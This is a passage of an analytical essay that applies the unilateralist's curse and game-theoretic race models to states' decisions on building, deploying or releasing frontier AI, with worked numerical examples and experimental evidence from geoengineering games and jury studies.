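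Governments also make separate errors, because each has its own secrets. Sacks cited unreleased models in American laboratories as proof that the American lead was larger than public tests showed, and Beijing cannot easily check that. American knowledge of China is also poor. Published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese AI computing as lower bounds. Cottier and Bye estimate that the Chinese site they studied in detail has compute equivalent to between 36,000 and 141,000 H100 chips.

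Most of those secrets concern what a rival can build, though, and a government that knows a rival is ahead still doesn't know whether the system would be safe. To judge safety, all governments rely on a young field of research, much of it public, so they could well share a mistake about whether developers can control a very capable system.

With only two capable states, the independence of their errors has a limited effect on the risk that at least one acts. At a true value of −1, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors lowers that risk only from 29% to 25%, and perfect correlation lowers it to 16%. Independence would matter much more if falling costs enabled ten states to take the same step.

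Domestic politics adds errors that have little to do with evidence. In July 2026 the White House's adviser praised light regulation, and by December members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block models. Elections and scandals can change a government's decision without any new finding about the technology. When a step is irreversible, each such change gives the state another chance to decide wrongly, as in the earlier calculation for states that reconsider every year.

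### Why capable states may be unusually optimistic

The formula treats capable states as a random sample, but states become capable partly by choice. A government that thought very capable AI would be a disaster would have had less reason to subsidise chip factories or let companies build enormous data centres. The states that reach the frontier may therefore be those that already placed a high value on building such AI, and some of them will have overestimated that value.

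A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a step has a true value of −1, and a state acquires the means to take it only if an early estimate comes out positive. Suppose also that the errors in its early and final estimates have a correlation of 0.5. Such a state goes ahead in its final decision 39% of the time, compared with 16% for a state chosen at random. With two such states, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 63%, compared with 29% for two states chosen at random, and almost as high as for six states chosen at random.

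The real effect is probably smaller, because much of the capacity did not come from judgments about risky AI. The United States had large technology companies, deep capital markets and the leading chip designers before anyone had to decide about superintelligence. Companies also buy chips to serve customers, and Epoch AI finds that the top frontier laboratories do not use much of the world's AI compute. Some governments will have invested for national advantage, which selects for self-interest rather than for overrating the benefits to everyone.

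Selection also affects how much evidence other states' restraint provides. If nineteen states could each take a step and declined, their refusals would be strong evidence against it. But a state that has built no frontier system because it could not pay for one has not decided against building. Abecassis and colleagues, who want mid-sized economies to join the frontier together, attribute those economies' absence to money and scale, not caution. A government deciding whether to build therefore cannot assume that the roughly 190 states without a frontier programme decided against having one.

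### The six premises applied to AI

Open-weight release fits the argument best, building fits it under some views of the danger, and ordinary commercial deployment fits it poorly.

1. **Several actors can each take the step.** Two states can build at the frontier, with a delay of some months for China. If law leaves the choice to companies, the number is higher in both countries. Release is open to every company that holds a set of weights, so this premise holds, though with far fewer states than the twenty in the climate example.

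2. **One is enough.** This is true of release, since a second publication of the same weights changes almost nothing. It is true of building if one system could cause a worldwide catastrophe. If the danger instead grows with the number of systems, or with how widely people rely on them, each further builder or deployer adds harm of its own.

3. **The effects fall on everyone.** An engineered disease or a system that escaped human control would not respect borders. Many harms from deployment, such as bad medical advice or lost jobs, fall mostly on the country that allowed the service.

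4. **Every actor wants the common good.** This is the weakest premise for states. Officials in Washington speak openly of winning, and the case for a partnership of mid-sized economies rests largely on their own sovereignty and prosperity. Governments do share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe that would also kill their own citizens, so the premise comes closest to holding for the most extreme risks.

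5. **No actor knows the true value, and each acts on its own estimate.** The first half is plainly true, given how widely researchers disagree. The errors overlap, especially among allies. Nothing in governments' public statements suggests that they discount their own optimism because others have held back, but the statements say too little about their reasoning to rule it out.

6. **The value does not depend on who takes the step.** Published weights work in the same way whoever published them, provided the model is the same. Building is different, because a developer that tests carefully and guards its weights well may make a safe system where a careless one would not. Only if nobody yet knows how to control such a system, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, does the builder's identity cease to matter.

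## How optimism differs from self-interest and fear of a rival

When one state takes a step that others reject, it may have honestly judged the risk to be smaller than they did. But governments do not reliably act for the common good, so there are other possible explanations. The state may agree with the others about the risk but expect to gain more from the step. Or it may dislike the step as much as they do and act only because it expects a rival to act first. In each case the least cautious state determines the outcome for everyone, but only a difference in estimates produces the unilateralist's curse.

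One way to tell these causes apart is to ask which of three changes would have stopped the state from acting. All states could have the same estimate of the step's value, the same interests (so that each counts the others' gains and losses as its own), or a guarantee that no other state will act.

| Why the state acts | With one shared estimate | With one set of interests | With a guarantee that nobody else will act |
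|---|---|---|---|
| It overrates the step | The curse disappears | It still acts | It still acts |
| It gains more than others do | It still acts | It holds back | It still acts |
| It fears coming second | It still acts | It holds back, because a rival's win would be as good as its own | It holds back |

A shared estimate can still be wrong, but adding more states then no longer raises the risk.

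These tests give different results for two cases that Bostrom and colleagues offer as possible examples of the curse. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced together the mechanism and published it. They thought that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, and that the benefit of ending it outweighed the harm of helping other countries get the bomb. A guarantee that everyone else would stay silent would not have stopped them, since everyone else was already silent. Going by their stated reasons, they disagreed with the governments about the value of publishing, as the curse requires.

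The other case is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He would probably have stayed silent if he had been guaranteed that Germany was not building one. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Fear, like optimism, can therefore rest on a mistaken estimate, but the mistake is about the rival rather than the value of the step.

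### States that want more than the others do

Economists call someone who enjoys a public good without paying for it a free rider. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) describes a nearly opposite problem, using the same example as Bostrom and colleagues, cooling the planet with aerosols. This might cost around eight billion dollars a year, which a medium-sized economy could afford. Countries also want different amounts of cooling, so the same amount may be good for one and bad for another. Weitzman calls such a thing a "gob", from "good or bad".

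If each country can add as much cooling as it likes at almost no cost, and the others cannot easily remove it, the world gets the highest amount that any country wants. Weitzman calls the country that wants the most cooling the free driver. If other countries could undo the cooling freely, they would keep overruling one another and the outcome would be undefined.

The arithmetic of the free-driver problem is very close to that of the unilateralist's curse, since in both cases the state that puts the highest value on a step decides for the whole group. Under the curse, that state is estimating what the step is worth to everyone, and its estimate is probably too high, whereas a free driver is correct about what the step is worth to itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model's weights is worth +10 to the country that releases them and −3 to each of four others. The total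 is −2, and all five countries know it, but the first country still releases the weights. Averaging their estimates of the total would change nothing, because the estimates already agree.

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested the prediction on 144 students in Bologna, who worked in pairs. Each pair represented a country, though the instructions never mentioned the climate. In the main part of the experiment, six pairs formed a world for 15 rounds. Two pairs wanted the world's total production to be 2, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. Each pair started a round with 150 points, then lost 4 points for every unit it produced and 10 for every unit by which the total missed its preferred level. Everyone knew these figures.

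Groups would have earned the most with a total of 6, but the average total was 9.8, almost exactly what the pairs that preferred the highest total wanted. Those pairs accounted for 86% of production. The groups earned 82% of the maximum possible, and pairs that wanted 10 earned about 65% more than pairs that wanted 2.

Other groups could also produce negative amounts, to cancel what somebody else had produced. Their total averaged 5.97, very close to the ideal of 6, but they earned only 34% of the possible maximum. They lost 22% of it to efforts that cancelled each other out and another 44% to large swings in the total, which was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds, zero or lower in about 23%, and 15 or higher in about 16%. Abatayo and colleagues think that pairs held back from extreme moves to avoid escalation, which made the total hard for everyone to predict. Even the pairs that wanted 2,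 which had the most to gain from cancelling, earned 33 points on average instead of 70. With only two pairs in a world, they lost only about 8% to swings but wasted more on cancelling each other out.

*Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar game with 192 students in Wyoming. The students had less chance to build trust because they played as individuals, could not communicate, and joined a new group of three in each of 20 rounds. One member of each group wanted a total of 2, one wanted 6 and one wanted 10, so the best total was again 6.

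| Version of the game | Average level reached | Average total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Equal starting points, contributions added together | 10.01 | 10.01 |
| Unequal starting points, contributions added together | 9.15 | 9.15 |
| Equal starting points, only the highest contribution counts | 9.48 | 15.50 |
| Equal starting points, with countermeasures | 6.06 | 19.32 |
| Unequal starting points, with countermeasures | 6.45 | 24.01 |

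In the first version, the player who wanted 10 units produced only 6.4 on average. The other two produced the rest, although they would have earned more by producing nothing. The group therefore overshot without any one player behaving as extremely as the theory predicts.

The version in which only the highest contribution counts is closest to a unilateralist situation, where one actor is enough. In this version, the player who wanted 10 produced 9.1 units on average, and about 6 units of the group's effort made no difference. Countermeasures brought the average level close to 6 again, but the groups earned only 25% to 50% of the maximum possible.

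Because every player knew everyone's payoffs, differences in estimates cannot explain these results. The experiments are weaker evidence about governments, since the students played for small sums and could not bargain across countries or pay one another to hold back. Some decisions about AI resemble the game, such as how quickly to build or how much safety testing to require, because countries can disagree over a range of levels. Publishing a model's weights has no intermediate level, so the countries that object cannot get a compromise.

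### States that fear coming second

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all the cognitive work that people do. The model does not require either state to be mistaken or to want more than the other. If the system is safe, the state that deploys first takes most of the prize. If it isn't, both states suffer the catastrophe, whichever of them caused it.

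Let V be the value of the prize, π the probability that the system is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each state, I the leader's cost of deploying, and S the follower's share of the prize. (V here is not the V* of the earlier formula.) The expected payoffs are:

Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. When a state compares leading with following, it subtracts one line from the other, and that cost cancels:

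Leader − Follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I

A state therefore prefers leading to following whenever V is above the preemption threshold, I/((1 − 2S)π), which does not depend on D. To decide whether deploying is worthwhile at all, the state must compare leading with no state deploying. Leading then breaks even only when V reaches (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D.

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deploying costs 10, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. The last column of the table shows how large the prize would have to be if the deciding state also counted the other state's losses.

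| Cost of catastrophe to each state | Preemption threshold | Break-even threshold | Threshold counting both states' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.5 | 137.5 | 262.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

If the prize is worth 100 and a catastrophe costs each state 500, the leader can expect −30 and the follower −100. Each state would therefore rather lead than follow, though both would be better off if nobody deployed. If the catastrophe costs 1,000, the expected payoffs fall to −130 and −200, so leading is still better by 70.

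Tan calls the range between the preemption and break-even thresholds the "suicide region". The region widens as D grows, so Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe does not deter the race. For the same reason, Tan expects that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightened governments, would slow the race only if it led them to change the payoffs.

In some of the table's cases, the leader deploys out of self-interest rather than fear. With a prize of 200 and a catastrophe cost of 500, the leader's expected payoff is +50, so it would deploy even without a rival. The follower's expected payoff is −100, so the combined payoff is −50. In this example, fear explains harmful deployment when the prize is between 12.5 and 137.5, and disregard for the other state's losses explains it when the prize is between 137.5 and 262.5.

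#### What the cancellation assumes

The harm from a catastrophe, D, cancels out because Tan's follower faces a rival that deploys, so the follower's own restraint cannot reduce the danger. But if holding back might mean that nobody deploys, restraint has some value and D matters again.

The same example can include doubt about whether the rival will deploy. Let q be the probability that the rival deploys if this state waits, and suppose that both states get zero if nobody deploys. With S = 0, the prize must now exceed (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π for the state to go first. If the rival is certain to deploy, this threshold is 12.5 for any D. If the rival is 90% likely to deploy, it is 25 when D is 500 and 37.5 when D is 1,000. For a prize of 100, a state should go first only if it thinks the rival is more than 30% likely to deploy when D is 500, and more than 65% likely when D is 1,000. A greater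 danger therefore makes the state less willing to go first, as long as it has some doubt about whether its rival will deploy.

The suicide region is therefore also a region in which mutual restraint can be stable. With a prize of 100 and a catastrophe cost of 500, a state that is sure its rival will wait gets 0 by waiting and −30 by deploying. It waits. If it is sure that the rival will deploy, it tries to deploy first. Game theorists call this pattern a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who settle for a rabbit if they doubt each other. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the race to superintelligence in similar terms, as a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. (In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced.)

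The difference matters for diplomacy because a guarantee that the rival will hold back is enough to stop the race in a stag hunt but only makes racing more attractive in a prisoner's dilemma.

### When a shared danger makes restraint stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how a growing danger can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game of trust. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to develop AGI receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c.

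A country whose rival keeps to the baseline can gain (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average by accelerating, but it brings the cost c on itself as well as on the rival. Restraint is therefore stable if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a slower country has a 30% chance of coming first. Accelerating alone then improves a country's prospects by 16, before counting the danger. A country's expected payoffs under a small and a large shared cost are:

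| What the countries do | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates and the rival does not | 66 | 46 |
| The rival accelerates and it does not | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When the harm from the danger is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When the harm is 30, a country prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it should accelerate too, because holding back would make it more likely to lose and, as in Tan's cancellation, it would suffer the harm either way.

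Tan attributes the disagreement to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start racing, while Tan describes a race already underway, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate regardless. The two results are compatible, because a large shared danger makes restraint attractive only to a country that thinks its restraint will make a difference.

In this model, the country should hold back if it believes the probability that its rival will also hold back is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. This threshold is about 53% in the example where the harm, c, is 30, and would be 16% if c were 100. The more dangerous the technology, the less a country needs to trust its rival in order to hold back, provided that both governments recognise the danger.

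*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, reaches a similar result from the probability of catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. That threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because it comes from comparing building alone with nobody building, and a state doesn't lose the race in either case. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

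Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and that earn something from their AI work in the meantime. In the example with a cost of 10, accelerating alone has a net benefit of 6 if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, countries can sustain restraint when the baseline pace earns each of them at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the baseline pace has to earn at least 6 more. An agreement that holds while AGI looks distant could therefore fail as it gets closer.

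#### How one state's optimism can cause another's fear

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks, and they note that different perceptions would change the results. Suppose the true harm from the danger is 30, but each country's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 14. A country that estimates the harm at less than 16 will accelerate even if it trusts its rival completely. Each country makes that mistake 16% of the time, and at least one of the two does so 29% of the time, the same odds as in the earlier example of two states and a harmful step.

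If the other country finds out, it should accelerate too, although its own estimate of the danger hasn't changed. One government's honest mistake can thus start a race even though the other has made no mistake. The two governments would give different reasons for racing.

### States that trust only themselves

Tan also considers a state that believes its own system would be safer than its rival's. If the winner takes everything, the advantage of leading becomes:

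Leader − Follower = π(self)V − I + D(π(self) − π(rival))

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", meaning the expected harm that a state thinks it would prevent by deploying before a less careful rival. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of AI company leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI.

The premium can be very large. If a state believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, and it would lose 500 in a catastrophe, the premium is 50. That is five times the cost of deploying, so the state would rather lead than follow even if AGI had no economic value. If the loss were 1,000, the premium would be 100. Among states that expect someone to deploy and trust their own system more than a rival's, those most worried about catastrophe therefore have the strongest reason to hurry.

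Tan writes that this result formalises the unilateralist's curse. The two are similar in that a well-meaning actor increases the danger by acting on its own judgment. But Bostrom and colleagues assume that a step has the same value whoever takes it, while the saviour premium exists only because the value depends on who takes the step. If both systems are equally safe, and both states know it, the premium is zero. The curse could still be just as strong, because either state might overestimate how safe both systems are.

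A would-be saviour and an optimist also respond differently to a guarantee that nobody else will deploy. In the example with a prize of 100 and a loss of 500 from catastrophe, a would-be saviour with an 80% chance of success expects −30 from deploying, so it would wait if it had that guarantee. The optimist, like the twentieth nation in the climate example, goes ahead even after nineteen others have declined, because it thinks the step is good in itself. Tan's formula also leaves out errors in the actors' estimates, so it cannot show how the risk grows with the size of those errors or with the number of actors, which is the main result of the original model.

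A version of the curse can still arise when states compare themselves with each other, though the error is then about which state should deploy rather than whether any should. If two states each think their own system is ten percentage points safer than the other's, at least one is wrong. If the systems are equally safe, the state that most overrates its own has the strongest reason to deploy first, much as the highest bidder in an auction tends to have overrated the prize.

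Giving the states the same interests would not help here, because a state that goes first to protect everyone is already trying to serve the common interest. If the states agreed on how safe each system is, the one with the less safe system would lose its extra reason to go first. The state with the safer system would keep that reason, and it might be right to go first if somebody was certain to deploy.

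### Matching the remedy to the cause

States can correct for optimism by pooling evidence, averaging their estimates, and treating other states' restraint as evidence that the step may be harmful. These remedies work because well-meaning states that disagree about a fact all have reason to want the right answer. They do little about a free driver, which already understands the facts but has different goals from the other states.

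Conflicting interests call for a bargain or a collective decision. Weitzman proposes a vote with different thresholds for raising and lowering the level. If doing too much is three times as harmful as doing too little by the same amount, raising the level should need a three-quarters majority and lowering it only a quarter of the votes. Suppose five countries with equal populations want levels of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10. A free driver would impose 10. Under Weitzman's rule, four countries would vote to go from 0 to 2, but only three would vote to go higher, so the level would stay at 2. In Weitzman's simple model, this minimises the total loss, and no country has to pay another. Weitzman concedes that the proposal is almost surely naive, partly because there are very few precedents for binding international votes.

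A state that fears coming second needs evidence about what its rival is doing, or a smaller penalty for losing. Verification can provide the evidence. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, Tan expects the leading state to use that time for safety and to weigh the full harm a catastrophe would do again. But a state could also learn from monitoring that its rival was about to deploy, and respond by deploying an unsafe system first.

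Sharing the prize reduces the penalty for losing, but a modest share has little effect. In the example with a catastrophe loss of 500, giving the follower a quarter of the prize raises the preemption threshold only from 12.5 to 25. The follower would need about 48% to raise it to 262.5, the threshold for a state that counts both states' losses. A promise to share would also have to bind a winner that might by then be far stronger than everyone else.

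Tan's other proposal is a deposit that a developer would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader would risk losing the deposit, so it would not cancel out. Reaching the same threshold would take a deposit of 1,000, twice the loss each state would suffer in the catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could post a deposit large enough to cover global ruin, though smaller deposits would still discourage some deployments. Deposits are easier to imagine for companies, which have a government above them, than for states.

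A remedy aimed at the wrong cause can make matters worse. A scientific finding that AGI is more dangerous than governments had thought should restrain an optimistic state, and it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which restraint is stable. But if each state is certain that its rival will deploy, the finding will not restrain either. If each also thinks it is more careful than its rival, the finding gives both a reason to hurry.

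Inspections would not stop a state that sincerely thinks building or deploying a risky AI system is good, but they would help other governments understand its motives. If a state goes ahead after inspectors have shown that its rivals have stopped and cannot quickly restart, it is probably not acting out of fear.

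## Whether rational states would correct for the curse on their own

An optimistic state could hold back without inspections, treaties or even talking to other states if it asked itself why none of them had acted. Its choice makes a difference only if no other state takes the step. In that case, the others have probably looked at their own evidence and concluded that the step would do harm. If their judgment is about as good as its own, the optimistic state should trust its favorable estimate less.

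The state doesn't need to find out whether its choice is decisive. Its choice makes no difference if another state takes the step anyway, so it can safely assume that all the others will hold back. Bostrom and colleagues take this reasoning from auction theory. A rational bidder for a tract offers what it would expect the tract to be worth if it learned that it had won, which is less than its estimate before the auction. Economists call this bid shading.

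In the earlier invented example, a government went ahead because it put the chance of catastrophe at 4%, just below the roughly 5% at which building stops being worthwhile. Suppose one other government could build and has decided against it. Its estimate is probably above 5%. If the first government guesses that the other's estimate is 8% and averages the two, it gets 6%. At that risk, building has an expected value of −0.26, so it should wait.

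Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot disagree about a probability if they start from the same beliefs and their current probabilities are common knowledge (everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on). Governments don't start from the same beliefs or publish honest probabilities, so the theorem offers little practical help. By contrast, a state can in principle reason from the assumption that its own decision is decisive without communicating with the others.

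### How much more cautious a state should be

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious actors should be in a simple case. The step's true value, V*, and each actor's independent error in estimating it follow bell curves centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor goes ahead only if its estimate is above a shared threshold, T, and the best T gives the group the highest expected value.

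A state that is the only one able to act should use a threshold of zero. With two states, suppose the first has an estimate of exactly T and the second has held back, so the second's estimate is below T. If the two estimates are X₁ and X₂, the expected value of the step is (X₁ + X₂)/3. The sum is divided by three because the starting expectation of zero counts as much as one more estimate. At the best threshold the first state has no reason to prefer either choice, so the expected value must be zero, and the second state's estimate must average −T. For normal distributions, that condition becomes

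aΦ(a) = φ(a)/3, where a = T/√6

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the area under the curve to the left of a. The solution is a ≈ 0.22, which makes T about 0.54. A lone state with an estimate of 0.54 would expect the step to be worth 0.27. With two states, the one that held back has an estimate of −0.54 on average, which cancels out the first state's estimate of 0.54.

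The threshold rises to about 1 with four states and 1.13 with five. It has a large effect on what the group does:

| Who can act | Chance that someone takes a step worth −1 | Chance that nobody takes a step worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One state | 16% | 16% |
| Two naive states | 29% | 2.5% |
| Two states with a threshold of 0.54 | 12% | 10% |
| Five naive states | 58% | 0.01% |
| Five states with a threshold of 1.13 | 8% | 5% |

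Two cautious states make both kinds of mistake less often than a single state would. The second state gives the group another chance to find strong evidence for a good step, and weak evidence no longer leads anyone to act. Over all the steps that five states might consider, the average gain is 0.33 with the higher threshold, compared with 0.21 for five naive states, 0.28 when only one state can act, and 0.40 with perfect knowledge.

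### When each state has only a yes or a no

Those results depend on each state knowing how strong its evidence is. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works through a cruder case in which each actor learns only whether its evidence points for or against the step. It adapts the jury model from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). When a jury has to be unanimous to convict, any one juror can prevent a conviction, just as any one state can take a risky step. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that if jurors take account of when their votes matter, the unanimity rule can produce many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

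Suppose that fifteen states could each take a step that is equally likely to be good or harmful, and that each has an independent signal that is right 75% of the time. All the states want the same outcome, and taking a harmful step is as bad as missing a good one. Naive states act whenever their own signal is favorable, so if the step is harmful, there is a 98.7% chance that at least one of them takes it.

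Naive action by every state is not an equilibrium, because a state could do better by changing only its own choice. If the other fourteen states are naive, the choice of a state with a favorable signal affects the outcome only when all fourteen have unfavorable signals. One of those signals cancels its own, and the remaining thirteen make the odds 3¹³ to 1, or about 1.6 million to 1, that the step is harmful, so the state should hold back.

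But the other states can all reason in the same way. If every state would hold back regardless of its signal, a state can't infer anything about the others' evidence from their restraint. A state with a favorable signal should then rely on that signal, which is right three times out of four, and act, so never acting is not an equilibrium either.

The essay finds a symmetric equilibrium, in which all the states follow the same rule, by letting them randomize. They hold back on an unfavorable signal and act with probability g on a favorable one. A state is willing to randomize only if acting and holding back look equally good to it, which requires

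0.75(1 − 0.75g)¹⁴ = 0.25(1 − 0.25g)¹⁴

The left side is the probability, if the step is good, that a given state gets a favorable signal and the other fourteen hold back. The right side is the probability of the same outcome if the step is harmful. When the two are equal, a decisive state with a favorable signal is as likely to face a good step as a harmful one. The solution is g ≈ 0.145, so a state with a favorable signal acts about one time in seven.

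| Number of states | Naive states take a harmful step | Rational states take a harmful step | Rational states miss a good step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 44% | 6% |
| 5 | 76% | 43% | 14% |
| 15 | 98.7% | 43% | 18% |
| Very many | almost 100% | 42% | 19% |

With the correction, the risk no longer approaches certainty as the group grows. But the correction has no effect with two states, because one favorable signal and one unfavorable signal exactly balance.

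Fifteen rational states also do worse than one state deciding for everybody. With good and harmful steps equally common, the fifteen are wrong about 30% of the time and the single state 25%. A majority vote would be far more accurate than either. In the version with thresholds, only a state with strong evidence acts. Here all favorable signals are identical, so the states that receive one act or hold back at random. The essay therefore suggests that Bostrom and colleagues may have been too optimistic in writing that rationality would lift the curse.

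No cabinet would make a decision like this at random. But its choice could depend on who holds office or which adviser speaks last, so other countries might be unable to predict it, and to them it would look much like a random choice.

The result also depends on the stakes. If a harmful step would do more harm than a good one would do good, a state might want to be at least 70% sure that a step is good before acting. Fifteen rational states would then take a harmful step only 12% of the time but miss a good one 67% of the time. In the example where a catastrophe is twenty times as bad as success is good, a state would need to be about 95% sure. A signal that is right 75% of the time could not make it that confident, so no rational state would act.

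Some of the difficulty comes from the assumption that nobody communicates. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) modifies the earlier jury models in two separate ways, by allowing limited communication between jurors and by allowing mistrials. With either change, there are general conditions under which jurors can vote according to their own evidence in equilibrium, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

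### What a government would have to know

To set the right threshold, a government needs at least a rough idea of how many others could act. Suppose five states can take a step worth −1, but each believes that only one other state can. They all use a threshold of 0.54 instead of 1.13, which raises the chance that at least one goes ahead from 8% to 27%. A government considering whether to build frontier AI could make a fair guess at how many others could do so. But before allowing an open-weight release, it would have to count everyone who has the weights, possibly including thieves it doesn't know about.

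A state also has to judge how good other states' information is, and how much of it is new. If the correlation between two states' errors is 0.5, the best threshold falls from 0.54 to 0.39, because the other state's restraint partly reflects evidence the first state has already counted. Governments that rely on the same test results and the same companies' disclosures should therefore learn less from one another's caution.

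The right threshold also depends on how the other state reasons. If the other state would never act, its restraint carries no information, and the threshold is zero. If it reasons in the same way, the threshold is 0.54. If it is naive, the threshold rises to 0.84, because a naive state holds back only when its own estimate is negative. But the cautious state can control only its own choice. At a true value of −1, the naive state still goes ahead 16% of the time, and at least one of the two goes ahead 19% of the time.

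Even a correct model of a rival's reasoning helps a state correct for the curse only if the rival has the same aims. When a government holds back because it would lose money or prestige by going ahead, its decision is weak evidence that going ahead would be bad for everyone.

The argument is also harder to apply when states become able to act at different times. The United States can build a frontier system some months before China can, so at that moment there is no Chinese restraint to observe. The argument can still apply, because if China would build the same system once it could, American restraint would mostly delay the outcome, so the American decision matters most if China would eventually decline. But American officials would then have to treat a decision China had not yet made as evidence about the risk.

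Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can correct for the curse well. Humans only approximate ideal reasoners, and governments can seldom reduce the value of a real step to a single number they can compare. They also note that their thresholds assume every actor knows the starting distribution, the size and independence of the errors, and the rule the others are following. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* is more optimistic about one of these assumptions, arguing that if actors started from different beliefs, naive action would still not generally become rational, especially if their signals were accurate.

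Armstrong questions whether individual actors need to be so rational, because institutions can catch their mistakes. Suppose a researcher finds a promising malaria drug by computer screening, but the same program flags possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because many later stages of testing exist to find such problems. But when leaded gasoline was introduced in the 1920s, governments had no effective way to catch pollution, so Armstrong argues that its designer should have been much more careful. A company that needs a government's approval before a release is in something like the researcher's position, while a government making the final decision is closer to the designer's, unless other countries can stop it.

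### What bidders and jurors do

Companies in real auctions seem able to make this correction. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites a 2003 study of federal auctions by Hendricks and colleagues, which found impressively rational behavior among the firms. But in the laboratory auctions described earlier, bidders in larger groups became more aggressive when they should have become more careful. Firms that bid repeatedly can find out what their tracts were worth and adjust. A government deciding whether to build the first system of a dangerous kind would have no earlier results of its own to learn from.

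Jury experiments are a closer parallel, since one person can determine the result. Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict that some jurors who think the defendant is innocent will vote to convict. Such a juror reasons that the vote matters only if everyone else has voted guilty, in which case the others probably have evidence that the juror lacks. The same reasoning would make an optimistic state hold back.

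Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the prediction in the laboratory. Individual jurors did respond to these strategic considerations. However, the theory predicted that a unanimity rule would convict more innocent defendants than a majority rule, and in the experiment it convicted fewer. A model that allows for people making mistakes could explain both the votes and the verdicts.

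Other experiments also found partial correction. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries than earlier studies, concludes that people vote strategically but generally less than the theory predicts. In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe found that the strategic model predicted behavior fairly well, although explaining some of their data seemed to require a mix of strategic voters and people who simply followed their own signals.

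A mixture like that is a serious problem when any one state can take a harmful step alone. If five of the fifteen states in the earlier example were naive and the other ten followed the equilibrium rule, at least one state would take a harmful step 84% of the time, compared with 43% if all fifteen followed the rule.

In most jury experiments, participants learn exactly how reliable their signals are, which no government could know about its own intelligence. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) left that information out, and people still voted strategically. Governments might therefore be able to correct roughly for the curse without the precise figures that the models use.

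### What people do when one of them can decide for all

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested the unilateralist's curse in eight experiments with 1,518 participants, and ran three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to hypothetical scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. In these cases, everyone who could impose an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it, so conflicting interests cannot explain the results.

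Lewis and colleagues found two opposing tendencies. People often imposed an event that, based on their own information, looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, so they sometimes declined to impose an event that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. But when only a few people could impose the event and they knew the stakes were high, their aversion to responsibility reduced the excess.

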